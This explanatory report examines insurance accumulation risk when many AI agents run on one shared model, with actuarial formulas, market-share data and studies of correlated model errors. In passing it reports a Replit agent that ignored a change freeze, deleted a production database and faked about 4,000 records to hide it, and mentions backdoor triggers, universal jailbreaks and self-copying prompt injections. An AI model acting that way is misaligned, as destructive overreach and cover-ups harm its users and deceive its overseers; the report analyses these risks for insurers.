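# Accumulation risk when many AI agents share one underlying model

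## What accumulation risk is and what AI agents share

Accumulation risk is the risk that one cause produces losses for many insured parties at the same time. One hurricane, for example, can damage thousands of insured houses in a night. AI agents may also create this risk. An agent is software built on a large AI model that can plan and then act, by placing orders, moving money or changing files, with little or no human supervision. Suppose that 5,000 firms run agents on the same model. One agent reconciles invoices, another maintains a web shop, and another tidies old customer records. The company behind the model then ships an update that makes the model slightly more likely to treat "clean this up" as permission to delete. All 5,000 firms now have an agent that is more likely to destroy data, even though none of them changed anything.

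Single losses of this kind already happen. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent from the coding company Replit, told to freeze all changes, deleted a production database and then faked about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion. One such deletion is an ordinary claim to an insurer, but thousands in one week are a different kind of problem because of how insurance works.

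### Why pooling works

Suppose an insurer's portfolio, the full set of policies it has sold, covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. The insurer should expect an average of ten losses a year, totaling $10 million. If the losses are independent, meaning that a loss at one firm doesn't change the chance of a loss at any other, the number of losses will fall between 4 and 16 in about 19 years out of 20. With 100,000 such firms, it will fall between about 940 and 1,060 equally often. The range shrinks from about 60% either side of the expected number to about 6%. This effect, the law of large numbers, lets the insurer charge each firm only a little more than its expected loss of $10,000 and still be fairly sure of paying every claim. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes independence of losses among its six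 criteria for an insurable risk.

Actuaries, the specialists who estimate future claims, commonly do this arithmetic with a frequency-severity model. Frequency is the number of loss events in a year, and severity is the size of each one. If *N* events occur, with sizes *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on, the year's total is

*S* = *X*₁ + *X*₂ + … + *X*ₙ, with *n* = *N*.

A computer simulates a year by drawing the number of events from one probability distribution and the size of each event from another, then adding up the sizes. It repeats this many thousands of times. The average total is the starting point for the premium. The total that only one year in 200 exceeds is a common yardstick for the capital an insurer must hold.

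The standard version of the model assumes that the sizes are independent of each other and of the number of events. The usual choices for the distribution of *N* also assume that a loss at one firm does not make a loss at another more likely. A shared AI model threatens this last assumption most directly.

If the 1,000 firms in the earlier example never lost data separately, but a shared fault hit all of them once a century on average, the average would still be ten losses a year. A premium based on that average would not change, but the insurer would pay nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year when the fault occurred. Selling more policies would no longer help, because with 100,000 firms such a year would cost $100 billion. Past claims would also be a poor guide, since an insurer with ten years of records would have about a 90% chance of having seen none. Real portfolios lie somewhere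 between this extreme case and full independence.

### What agents have in common

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which many separate products and agents are built. The model provider is the company that trains the model and serves it to others. A deployment is one organisation's use of an agent, with its own task, tools and permissions. Different firms may also share several layers between the model and the deployment. The faults in the table come from a July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues, with contributors from insurers, universities and AI companies.

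| Shared layer | What it does | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds | An attacker poisons the training data, and the model behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears |
| Provider's serving system and updates | Runs the model for customers and replaces old versions with new ones | In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, and reversed the change a week later after users found it sycophantic |
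| Agent framework | Connects the model to tools, memory and permissions so that it can act | A flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce could leak customer records from every agent on the platform |
| Tools and protocols | Give agents a standard way to call outside services | A vulnerability in the Model Context Protocol, which nearly all agent developers have adopted |
| Cloud | Supplies computing, storage and networks | An outage across a whole region takes agents offline |

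Two firms can share some of these layers and not others. If one firm's agent runs on Anthropic's model and another's runs on OpenAI's, both agents may still use the same protocol and the same data centre. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the cloud infrastructure on which agents depend. With open models, anyone can download the weights and run them. Companies that run their own copies get no overnight update from the provider, so such an update can't cause a loss across these companies. But any flaw in the weights stays in each copy until the company running it installs a new version.

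Trout and colleagues name two things that should limit the damage from a failure at a model provider. Providers run several families of models, which fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup with a rival provider. Both help in an outage, when the developer can see that the model has stopped answering and switch. They help much less with the update in the opening example, because an agent that deletes the wrong records still answers promptly. Trout and colleagues warn in the same report that agents often fail silently, producing plausible but wrong output while appearing to work normally, so a developer may not realize it needs to switch to the backup.

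Sharing one model also has an advantage, because the provider can send a fix to everyone as fast as it sent the fault. Trout and colleagues call rapid patching an underappreciated benefit of a fast-moving technology, and contrast it with toxic substances, where claims keep emerging for decades. Rapid patching limits how long a fault can cause new losses, but it doesn't recover data that has already been deleted.

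### Three ways losses come together

Accumulation can begin without a supplier failing. Trout and colleagues sort the sources of accumulation risk into single points of failure, correlation and systemic risk.

A single point of failure is a component whose breakdown takes down nearly everything that depends on it. The overnight update is an example of this risk, as are a cloud outage and a bug in a popular application. Another is a provider's decision to withdraw a widely used model, which changes the risk at many businesses at once even though nothing has gone wrong. An insurer can begin to measure this exposure by asking each policyholder which suppliers it uses and adding up the answers.

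In this taxonomy, correlation means that separate deployments suffer higher losses from the same outside trigger, even if their suppliers are entirely different. One example is a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards of many models because they all have a similar weakness. An insurer cannot detect this exposure by counting suppliers or remove it by spreading policies across several providers.

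The same is true of legal change, the one source on the list that involves no technical fault. Suppose an appeals court rules that a company is liable for every false statement its agent makes to a customer. The expected cost of claims rises for every policyholder with a customer-service agent, whichever model it runs on, even though the agents behave as before and the insurer set its premiums under the old law. New legislation or a regulator's decision could have the same effect. In the 1980s, unpredicted shifts in legal doctrine helped bring the markets for general liability and property-casualty insurance close to collapse.

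Systemic risk arises when agents affect one another. They may fail to coordinate, work against each other or collude, and one agent can change how the next behaves. In an early, harmless case in 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing Chat into an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot then picked up those posts as context for later conversations, creating a loop that nobody had designed and making the persona easier to bring out. To find this kind of exposure, an insurer would need a map of which agents interact with which, and no such map exists.

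These categories overlap. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Researchers have built injections that copy themselves from one agent to the next. Trout and colleagues classify these as correlation, presumably because nearly all agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, but the losses would spread by contagion. How far they spread would depend as much on the connections between agents as on the vulnerability.

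The evidence behind the categories is uneven. Courts have changed the law and cloud services have failed, but the report identifies only proof-of-concept attacks on weaknesses common to all agents. None of its examples of trouble among interacting agents caused a catastrophic loss.

### How concentrated the market is

The case for worrying about single points of failure rests largely on Trout and colleagues' report that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. Their source, a venture-capital firm's annual market study (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), gave Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, or 88% together.

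According to a footnote, those percentages approximate dollars spent on models through the API, the interface by which a company's own software calls a model, rather than the number of deployments. In a survey, about 500 US decision-makers reported what share of their AI workloads used each model. Tully and colleagues then weighted the answers by the scale of each company's application and compared the results with published financial figures.

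The difference matters to an insurer. A bank that spends $10 million a year on one provider counts as much in such a figure as a thousand dental practices that spend $10,000 each, but the insurer would write one policy for the bank and a thousand for the practices. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, used records from the corporate-spending company Ramp and found that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic.

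The 88% is also a year old. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the next edition of the same study, puts Anthropic at 55% of enterprise API spending, OpenAI at 31% and Google at 9%. Together, the three receive 95% of that spending, but 69% of all company spending on deploying AI, including applications. The survey reached nearly 400 US decision-makers in September 2026, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, a Chinese newspaper report on the study. Extending the trend much further back would be rash because the measure has changed. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025), in which the three companies' shares add up to 77%, measured usage, while the later editions measure spending.

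Open models account for 4% of what US enterprises spend on models but 19% of the tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Price explains the gap. Open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones about $0.70, according to 岳, and at those prices 19% of the tokens should account for about 4% of the spending. The market therefore looks less concentrated when measured by tokens than by dollars, although Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, takes 61% of the spending on open models.

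OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models, and agents generate 80% of the tokens on it, so it is one of the few places where anyone can observe agent traffic directly. 吕 (2026) reported in *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国* that, by 1 November 2026, Chinese models had processed more tokens there than American ones for 27 weeks in a row. Developers who choose among hundreds of models are hardly typical of insured businesses, so this does not overturn the survey figures, but it shows that measured model shares depend heavily on which users are counted.

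Counting customers gives yet another answer. In October 2026, 44.8% of the businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 56.8% paid for AI at all, so at least half of the businesses that paid for AI paid both companies. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 large companies and found that 81% use three or more model families in testing or production. They also found that companies choose different models for different jobs, so a firm that uses three models may still run any given agent on only one.

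The surveys disagree about which company leads. Wang and colleagues put OpenAI at about 56% of large companies' spending in January 2026, a month after Tully and colleagues had put Anthropic well ahead. The results differ partly because the January survey left out startups, including the AI coding companies that buy heavily from Anthropic. Each study also comes from an investor in the company it ranks first, which may be relevant. For accumulation risk, the order matters less than the small number of providers.

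Agent framework providers rank differently from model providers. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports that of 162 enterprises that named a primary platform for their agents in August 2026, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. Anthropic leads by a wide margin in model spending but is a distant third here. An insurer that asked its policyholders only about their model would misjudge which of them a framework fault could affect.

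None of these counts measures the share of deployed agents that depend on the three providers. Trout and colleagues list that percentage among the measures that nobody systematically tracks, which is in some tension with their headline figure of "over 80% of deployments". The safest reading of that figure is that the three providers receive most of the money that American enterprises pay for model access.

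### How large is the shared part?

Leung and colleagues examined 55 kinds of AI threat and judged the concentration of foundation models to be the clearest new problem for insurability, because one upstream failure could produce claims at many insurers at once. This judgement is about the structure of the market and does not establish how large the losses would be.

Even a perfect count of the agents on each model would show only how many firms a fault could reach, and the number that lose money could be far smaller. In the opening example, some of the 5,000 agents have no permission to delete anything. Others must ask a person first, or work on data that the firm can restore from last night's backup. Many deletions would also have happened without the update, because somebody at one firm wrote a careless instruction or gave an agent access it did not need. Those losses are local, so pooling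 still works for them.

The evidence therefore needs to show how large the shared part of the risk is compared with the part specific to each deployment. The insurer can absorb ten extra claims caused by the update among the 5,000 firms, but it may not be able to pay 3,000.

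## What the mathematics shows when losses share a cause

A shared cause can leave an insurer's average loss unchanged and still make its worst years far worse. In the frequency-severity model, *S* is the year's total loss, *N* the number of loss events and *X* the size of one event. If the sizes are independent of each other and of *N*, the average total E[*S*] and its variance Var(*S*) are

E[*S*] = E[*N*] × E[*X*]

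Var(*S*) = E[*N*] × Var(*X*) + Var(*N*) × E[*X*]²

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is a typical distance from the mean in the original units. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues, 2022), a survey of how actuaries treat cyber risk, calls these equations Wald's formulas.

The Var(*X*) term reflects how much losses differ in size, and the Var(*N*) term reflects how much the number of losses differs from year to year. A shared cause mainly affects Var(*N*), and can do so without changing E[*N*], the expected number of losses, on which the premium depends. Most of the examples below set every loss at $1 million, so only the number of losses varies.

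### How correlation shrinks a portfolio

Suppose an insurer covers *K* deployments, each at a different firm and with the same chance *p* of a loss in a year. Each deployment counts as 1 if it has a loss and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of each count is *p*(1 − *p*), and if the losses are independent, the variance of the total count is *Kp*(1 − *p*).

If the losses are not independent, every pair of deployments adds a further amount. Let *r* be the correlation between any two deployments: 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. Each deployment forms a pair with *K* − 1 others, and each of these pairings adds *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). The total is

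Var(*N*) = *K* × *p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*K* − 1)*r*]

The factor in square brackets is the price of dependence. Dividing *K* by it gives the effective number of deployments:

effective number = *K* / [1 + (*K* − 1)*r*]

The effective number is the number of independent deployments for which the share with a loss would vary as much from year to year as it does in the actual portfolio. It equals *K* when *r* = 0 and 1 when *r* = 1. As *K* grows, it approaches 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.04, the effective number cannot exceed 25, even in a portfolio of a million deployments.

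A correlation of 0.04 between the losses of two firms has a negligible effect on their combined risk. But 10,000 deployments form about 50 million pairs, and the small covariance of each pair adds to the variance of the total loss.

### Ten thousand deployments and one shock

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployments, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect 100 a year, with a standard deviation of 10. The 1-in-200-year result is about 126 losses, so the insurer needs $126 million to cover its losses in 99.5% of years.

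Now move part of the same risk into a shared cause. Each deployment has an ordinary loss rate of 0.8% a year. In addition, a shock arrives with a probability of 1% a year, and when it does, it hits each deployment with a probability of 20%. An ordinary year brings about 80 losses and a shock year about 2,064. The average is still almost exactly 100:

0.99 × 80 + 0.01 × 2,064 ≈ 100

The deployments' losses are correlated because the loss rate varies between years. Within each type of year, the deployments fail independently, so the covariance between any two of them equals the variance of the yearly loss rate. That rate is 0.8% in most years and 20.64% in a shock year, which gives a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1984² ≈ 0.00039. Dividing by *p*(1 − *p*), or about 0.0099, gives *r* ≈ 0.04. If one deployment has had a loss this year, the chance that another has too is about 5%, compared with 1%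 if losses were independent.

The effective number is about 25, and the standard deviation rises from 10 losses to 198. The 1-in-200-year result is about 2,060 losses, more than 16 times the earlier figure. It is about 2,060 because one year in 100 is a shock year, and half of the shock years bring more losses than that.

Selling more policies barely reduces the insurer's risk per policy. As the next table shows, the 1-in-200-year loss with the shock stays at about a fifth of covered deployments, however many there are.

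| Deployments | Effective number with the shock | 1-in-200-year losses if independent | 1-in-200-year losses with the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 4% of deployments | about 21% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 1.9% | about 21% |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1.3% | about 21% |
| 100,000 | 25 | 1.1% | about 21% |

The effective number describes ordinary variation and can be misleading about extremes. In a portfolio of 25 independent deployments, each with a 1% chance of loss, the 1-in-200-year result would be two losses, or 8% of the portfolio. The shock portfolio has the same effective number, but its 1-in-200-year result is more than twice as bad because all of its extra variation comes from a few very bad years. For similar reasons, Awiszus and colleagues warn against relying on linear correlation, which practitioners often use to add dependence to their models ad hoc.

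These results do not come from fixing every loss at $1 million. If loss sizes instead vary with a mean of $1 million and a standard deviation of $2 million, Wald's formulas show that the standard deviation of the independent portfolio's total rises from $10 million to $22 million. For the portfolio with the shock, it rises from $198 million to $199 million. The simplification would matter more if the shock also made losses larger, for example because the fault that deleted the records also damaged the backups.

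An insurer's premiums have to cover the return on the capital it holds. To survive a 1-in-200-year loss, the insurer with independent risks needs about $26 million beyond its expected claims, or $2,600 per policy. The insurer facing the shock needs about $196,000 per policy. If investors want 8% a year on that capital, a $10,000 premium rises by about $200 for the first insurer and $15,700 for the second. Leung and colleagues expect that a premium high enough to cover the largest correlated loss from a foundation model failure would be more than customers would pay. However, they assume that every policyholder using the failed model could claim at once, which is a much harsher shock than one that reaches a fifth of them.

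Spreading the policies over several models would help if the models had separate shocks. If the 10,000 deployments are split equally among three models, each with its own independent 1% annual chance of a shock, some shock arrives about every 34 years but can reach only a third of the portfolio. The effective number rises to about 76, and the 1-in-200-year result falls to about 770 losses, which is still six times the result under full independence. This large improvement depends on the models failing separately, which only experiments can establish.

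An insurer could learn little of this from past claims, because ten years of records will probably contain no shock. An insurer that relied on such records would expect 80 losses a year and charge 20% too little, and it would see no sign that a year with 2,000 losses was possible. If the ten years included one shock, the average would be 278 losses a year, and the insurer would charge almost three times the right amount.

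### When nobody knows the error rate

Losses can also move together without any sudden event. Suppose a provider releases a new model, and all 10,000 deployments adopt it. Nobody knows whether agents built on it will cause losses at a rate of 0.5% or 1.5% a year, and the two are equally likely. Given the true rate, each agent causes losses independently of the others, depending on its own task and data. Statisticians call this a mixture model because the distribution of losses blends the distributions for each possible rate.

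The insurer should again expect 100 losses. But it will really get about 50 or about 150, and the standard deviation is about 51 losses instead of 10. The variance has two sources:

Var(*N*) = average variance at a known rate + variance caused by not knowing the rate

Here the parts are about 99 and 50² = 2,500, and the square root of their sum is 51. The part for a known rate grows in proportion to *K*, while the part for the unknown rate grows with *K*², so in a large enough portfolio, uncertainty about the rate accounts for nearly all of the total.

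The correlation in this example is only 0.0025, far too small to notice by comparing pairs of firms, yet it cuts the effective number from 10,000 to about 380. The 1-in-200-year result is about 180 losses, which would hurt an insurer that had planned for 126 but is far below 2,060.

The shock in the earlier example is an extreme case of the same model, with a rate of 0.8% in 99 years out of 100 and 20.64% in the other. Awiszus and colleagues describe a continuous-time version, the Cox process, in which the rate of incidents changes at random. The rate might jump when someone finds a way to exploit widely used software and fall when security improves. Given the path of the rate over time, incidents at different firms are independent. Incidents in a Cox process also cluster in time, because a high rate one month is often followed by a high rate the next, and Awiszus and colleagues cite statistical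 evidence of such clustering in cyberattacks.

In these models, a flaw common to every agent does not by itself make losses arrive together. Suppose 10,000 firms each use one agent, and all the agents run on a model known to destroy valuable data at 1% of firms each year, when it encounters certain unusual file names. Each firm has its own files, so a loss at one firm does not make a loss at another more likely. The insurer will see about two losses a week and between 80 and 120 in nearly every year, just as it would if the agents had nothing in common. These losses are expensive, but they are predictable enough for the insurer to include in the premium.

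Uncertainty about a stable flaw doesn't last long either. In the example with two possible rates, the first year's losses would almost certainly show which rate is correct. A rate of 0.5% would produce between 36 and 64 losses in 19 years out of 20, and a rate of 1.5% would produce between 126 and 174. The insurer could then correct its premium at renewal, so it would have misjudged only one year.

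Accumulation therefore requires the loss rate to rise for many deployments at once, before the insurer can react. A faulty model update can cause this, and so can a change outside the model. For example, every agent might misread the dates in a new government invoice format. The flaw may have been in the model since its release, but it causes no losses, and so no claims, until the format becomes compulsory and thousands of agents encounter it in the same week. A hidden trigger planted by an attacker would work the same way, except that the attacker would choose the date.

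Frequent updates may remove known flaws, but each new version also gives the insurer a new error rate to learn, and claims from the old version become a weaker guide to it.

### A floor under the risk

The 1-in-200-year loss ignores how large losses get beyond that threshold, which is a weakness in a measure of shared risk. If the shock in the example instead had only a 0.2% chance of arriving each year but hit every deployment when it did, the average would still be 100 losses. The 1-in-200-year loss would fall to about 105, lower than for a portfolio of fully independent risks, because a year in which all 10,000 deployments fail would occur less often than once in 200 years.

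Expected shortfall avoids this problem. It is the average loss across the worst years, for example the worst 0.5% of them. For a random loss *Y* and a level *τ* between 0 and 1, it is

ES(*Y*) = [1/(1 − *τ*)] × the integral of VaRᵤ(*Y*) from *u* = *τ* to *u* = 1

where VaRᵤ(*Y*), the value at risk, is the loss that *Y* stays within with probability *u*. The 1-in-200-year loss is the value at risk for *u* = 0.995. At *τ* = 0.995, the expected shortfall of the portfolio with the rare but total shock is more than 4,000 losses, against about 130 for independent risks.

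Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, use expected shortfall to prove that a shared shock puts a floor under the risk of a group of agents. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington. They write the harm from agent *k* in one episode, meaning one bounded stretch of activity, as

*L*ₖ = *a*ₖ × *M* × *B* + *ξ*ₖ

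*B* equals 1 if the shared shock occurs, which happens with probability *q*, and 0 otherwise. *M* is the size of the shock, and *a*ₖ is agent *k*'s exposure to it. The last term, *ξ*ₖ, is the harm specific to that agent, with an average of *μ*.

The theorem, number 2.4 in the monograph, concerns the average harm per agent as the number of agents grows without limit. It assumes that

- the agents' own harms all follow the same distribution, have a finite variance and are independent of each other and of the shock;
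- the exposures *a*ₖ average out to 1;
- the shock is no more likely than the tail that expected shortfall examines, so *q* ≤ 1 − *τ*.

Under these conditions, the expected shortfall of the average harm approaches

*M* × *q*/(1 − *τ*) + *μ*

while the expected harm is only *M* × *q* + *μ*. The gap between them is *M* × *q* × *τ*/(1 − *τ*), and adding agents does not reduce it. Without the shock, expected shortfall would fall all the way to the expected harm.

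The proof begins with the law of large numbers, which makes the agents' own harms average out to the constant *μ*. This leaves *M* × *B* + *μ*, where only the shock is random. The worst fraction 1 − *τ* of episodes includes every episode with a shock, so the shock occurs in a fraction *q*/(1 − *τ*) of them and adds *M* × *q*/(1 − *τ*) to their average harm.

Nagaraj and Lee illustrate the result with *M* = 1, *μ* = 0.15, *q* = 0.03 and *τ* = 0.95. The expected harm is 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18. The floor is 0.03/0.05 + 0.15 = 0.75, about four times as high. In their simulations of up to 2,048 agents over 400,000 episodes, the expected shortfall settled at 0.752.

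The simulation confirms the algebra but provides no evidence about real agents. Nagaraj and Lee say they chose the parameters to make the structure visible and did not estimate them from data. They call calibration the main obstacle and consider it largely unsolved, because the entire historical record may contain at most one event that affected every agent.

Nagaraj and Lee describe the result as the equivalent, for agents, of a limit that Vasicek and Gordy derived for loan portfolios in the early 2000s. A bank can diversify away the misfortunes of individual borrowers but not a recession that affects all of them. The theorem shows what follows if agents on a shared model face a common shock, but it cannot establish whether they face one or how large it is. The gap is tiny if *q* or *M* is tiny.

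The exposures *a*ₖ only have to average 1, so a fifth of the agents could bear the whole shock while the rest escaped. The floor depends on the average exposure across the group. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a provider can reduce that average by releasing an update in stages, so that a fault reaches only some of the agents before anyone notices. If the fault could not reach half of them, the shock's contribution to the floor would halve.

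Assuming that the agents' own harms are independent is a stronger assumption, because agents increasingly read and act on each other's output. Nagaraj and Lee relax it by letting each agent copy a fraction *λ* of the average behaviour of its peers. This multiplies the average harm by 1/(1 − *λ*), so with *λ* = 0.6 the floor in their illustration rises from 0.75 to 1.875.

Nagaraj and Lee also consider agents that share no model but copy each other more under stress. In one example, *λ* is 0.1 in normal conditions and 0.6 in the 3% of episodes that are stressed. The expected harm is 0.173 and the expected shortfall is 0.292, however many agents there are. If agents behave like this, running different models would not remove the shared risk. They call the extra copying under stress a conjecture and note that no experiment has tested it. The closest evidence they cite points to weak copying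 in calm conditions. In a replay of a classic trading experiment, language models followed their own private information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for financial professionals.

### Windstorms, worms and earlier shock models

Common-shock models come from reliability engineering, where one voltage surge may destroy several components of a machine. Lindskog and McNeil (2003), in *Common Poisson Shock Models*, trace the idea to work by Marshall and Olkin in 1967 and adapt it to insurance and credit. In their version, several types of shock arrive independently, each at its own average rate, and every shock has some chance of causing each kind of loss. They give natural catastrophes, recessions and failing IT systems as examples of shocks.

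Engineers distinguish fatal shocks, which destroy every component they reach, from shocks that a component may survive. The shock in the example with 10,000 deployments is survivable, since four out of five deployments survive it. Lindskog and McNeil show how to rewrite any model with survivable shocks as one with fatal shocks, which makes the calculations much easier. The method is to count only the shocks that cause losses and sort them by exactly which losses they cause.

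Lindskog and McNeil's main example concerns windstorms in France and Germany. Over five years, an insurer expects 25 French losses and 30 German ones, or 55 in total. If no storm could cause losses in both countries, the variance of the total would also be 55. They then suppose that western, central and pan-European storms can each damage both countries, with different probabilities. The expected total is still 55, but the variance rises to 85.

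It rises further, to 95, if the losses from a single storm are as closely linked as possible, so that a pan-European storm that causes a loss in one country always causes one in the other. The insurer's expected claims and the number of storms are the same in both cases. The earlier example of AI agents assumed that, once the shock arrives, each deployment has an independent 20% chance of a loss. If the shock instead hit whole groups together, such as every firm that gives its agent the same permissions, the number of losses in a shock year would vary much more.

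*The Common Shock Model for Correlated Insurance Losses* (2007) lets shocks affect the sizes of claims as well as their number. It also shows how to estimate the strength of the shocks from the combined data of several insurers, which partly makes up for each insurer having seen too few shocks on its own.

Cyber insurance researchers began studying correlation at about the same time, after a series of computer worms had exploited flaws in Microsoft Windows. In *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, Böhme and Kataria (2006) distinguish internal correlation, which links the computers inside one firm, from global correlation, which links different firms in an insurer's portfolio. An attack by a dishonest employee can affect many systems in one firm but is unlikely to coincide with attacks elsewhere, while a worm spreads both within and between firms.

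In a companion paper, *On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance* (2006), Böhme and Kataria argue that internal correlation influences whether a firm wants insurance, while global correlation influences what the insurer must charge. A firm that runs its invoicing, customer service and stock control on one AI model has high internal correlation and a good reason to buy cover. But if thousands of other firms use the same model, the insurer faces high global correlation and has to charge more.

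Böhme and Kataria also tried to measure correlation, for which earlier writers had offered mainly anecdotes. They fitted several models to records from a honeynet, a network of decoy computers set up to attract attacks. One was the beta-binomial model, a mixture model in which the shared rate can take any value between 0 and 1. Its variance contains the factor 1 + (*K* − 1)*r*. The estimates were rough, and they describe correlation between attacks rather than between insured losses. Many firms may face the same attack in a week when only a few lose money.

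### The tools exist, but the data do not

Insurers have long dealt with losses that share a cause. They cover hurricanes and earthquakes, and no competent insurer assumes that losses to houses on the same coast are independent. Awiszus and colleagues describe several ways to include dependence in a frequency-severity model: shared risk factors, Cox processes, and copulas, which are functions that join separate loss distributions into a joint one. For incidents that spread from firm to firm, they describe Hawkes processes, in which each incident temporarily raises the chance of more.

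The objection is right that a shared AI model does not make the frequency-severity approach unusable. An insurer could add a shock to its simulation in an afternoon. The insurer would then have to enter the shock's probability and its reach (the share of deployments that suffer a loss), and the results depend heavily on both.

In the example with 10,000 deployments, the 1-in-200-year result is about 2,060 losses when the reach is 20%. It falls to 180 when the reach is 1% and rises to about 5,040 when the reach is 50%. The expected number of losses changes much less, from 81 at 1% to 130 at 50%. An insurer that confused a reach of 1% with one of 50% would misjudge its expected claims by a factor of 1.6, but the capital it needs beyond them by a factor of about 50.

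The shock's yearly probability matters just as much near the threshold. With a reach of 20%, the 1-in-200-year result is about 2,030 losses if the probability is 0.6%, and about 110 if it is 0.4%. Distinguishing these probabilities using claims alone would take many centuries of stable records, but AI models change within months.

Hurricanes pose a milder form of the same problem, because insurers have long weather records and know that a storm in Florida will not damage houses in Japan. Awiszus and colleagues note that dependent cyber risks have no such simple geographical limits, that data are scarce, and that old observations become less useful because the threats keep changing.

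Insurers may fail to learn even from past shocks. *Is accumulation risk in cyber methodically underestimated?* (Zeller and Scherer, 2024) examines what happens when claims records leave out the shared cause. A claims handler has to decide whether the policy covers a loss, and may never record which software flaw caused it. If one flaw causes losses at five firms and the records identify it at only three, the insurer will see two apparently unrelated incidents and one event that affected three firms.

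Zeller and Scherer use a deliberately simple portfolio of ten companies. On average, each year has one event that affects a single company, one that affects two, and so on up to one that affects all ten, so the expected number of incidents per year is 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55. If the insurer recognises every shared cause, its 1-in-200-year estimate is 113 incidents. The estimate falls to 90 if it recognises the cause in half of the affected companies, and to 76 if it treats all incidents as unrelated.

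The expected number stays at 55 throughout, because the insurer misses no claims and only misjudges their causes. Its price for each policy is therefore correct. Zeller and Scherer consider this dangerous because the mistake does not show up in average profits. The insurer discovers it only after suffering a loss it had modelled as nearly impossible.

Some shared causes are easier to recognise than others. In early 2021, attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server, and affected an estimated 60,000 organisations within a few months. News coverage made the connection obvious. Later that year, researchers disclosed flaws in the Windows software that manages printing. Zeller and Scherer argue that claims from these flaws would be much harder to connect, because the damage could appear in a different system after an arbitrary delay.

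Losses caused by AI agents could easily resemble the printing case. One firm might report missing customer records, another a batch of wrong payments and a third a broken website, months apart. To connect them, the insurer would need to know which model and version each agent was using on the day of the mistake, and what instructions and permissions it had. Unless the insurer collects these details on its claims form, it could have an accurate average after ten years of AI claims but no estimate of the shock.

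Until better records exist, insurers have to rely partly on judgement. For Munich Re's *Key insights into systemic cyber risk*, the reinsurer and the risk-modelling company CyberCube surveyed 93 cybersecurity experts about widespread malware and cloud outages, in areas where the two companies describe the data as "limited or non-existent". Similarly, for AI agents, Nagaraj and Lee recommend taking the shock's probability and size from expert opinion or stress assumptions, then testing how much the answer changes when those inputs change.

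## Experiments on whether AI models fail together

An insurer that adds a shared shock to its loss model needs to know how many deployments the shock would reach. Experiments on AI models offer only indirect evidence. Researchers typically give several models the same questions, mark the answers and calculate the error correlation, the degree to which the models fail on the same cases beyond what independent failures would give. The results often lie between 0.4 and 0.8. These figures describe wrong answers to identical questions, and an insurer has to work out what they imply for losses at firms whose agents do different jobs. A correlation of only 0.04 between losses is enough to make 10,000 deployments equivalent to about 25 independent ones. If losses were as correlated as the errors in these experiments, agents that share a model would be close to uninsurable.

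### Wrong answers in common

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. HELM has the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions, and a leaderboard from the company Hugging Face has the answers of 349 models to 12,032. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

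Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models that both got a question wrong would give the same answer a third of the time if they chose among those options at random. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance rate to 12.7%, and the average pair agreed 42% of the time. On both leaderboards, nearly every pair agreed more often than expected by chance. Two HELM models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

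They then looked for what predicts agreement. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added about 8. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2 points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy added more than 5. Accurate models therefore tend to make the same mistakes even when different companies build them. This is a problem for insurers because their policyholders will mostly want accurate models.

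In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues compared the ratings with those of human reviewers. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the gaps between model and human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Having the same developer made no clear difference to the correlation.

The agreement rate on the leaderboards covers only questions that two models both got wrong. It could be 60% whether such questions are common or rare, so it doesn't measure how often the models fail together.

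### Copies of one model

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured joint failure directly. In a prediction market, traders bet on an answer, and the resulting price serves as the group's estimate. The traders in this simulation were AI agents choosing between one true and one false answer to questions about common misconceptions.

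Across four families of small open models, the errors of two copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. For models from different families the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Raising the number of copies from 5 to 40 barely changed the equivalent number of independent agents, and a market of ten copies did no better than a single agent.

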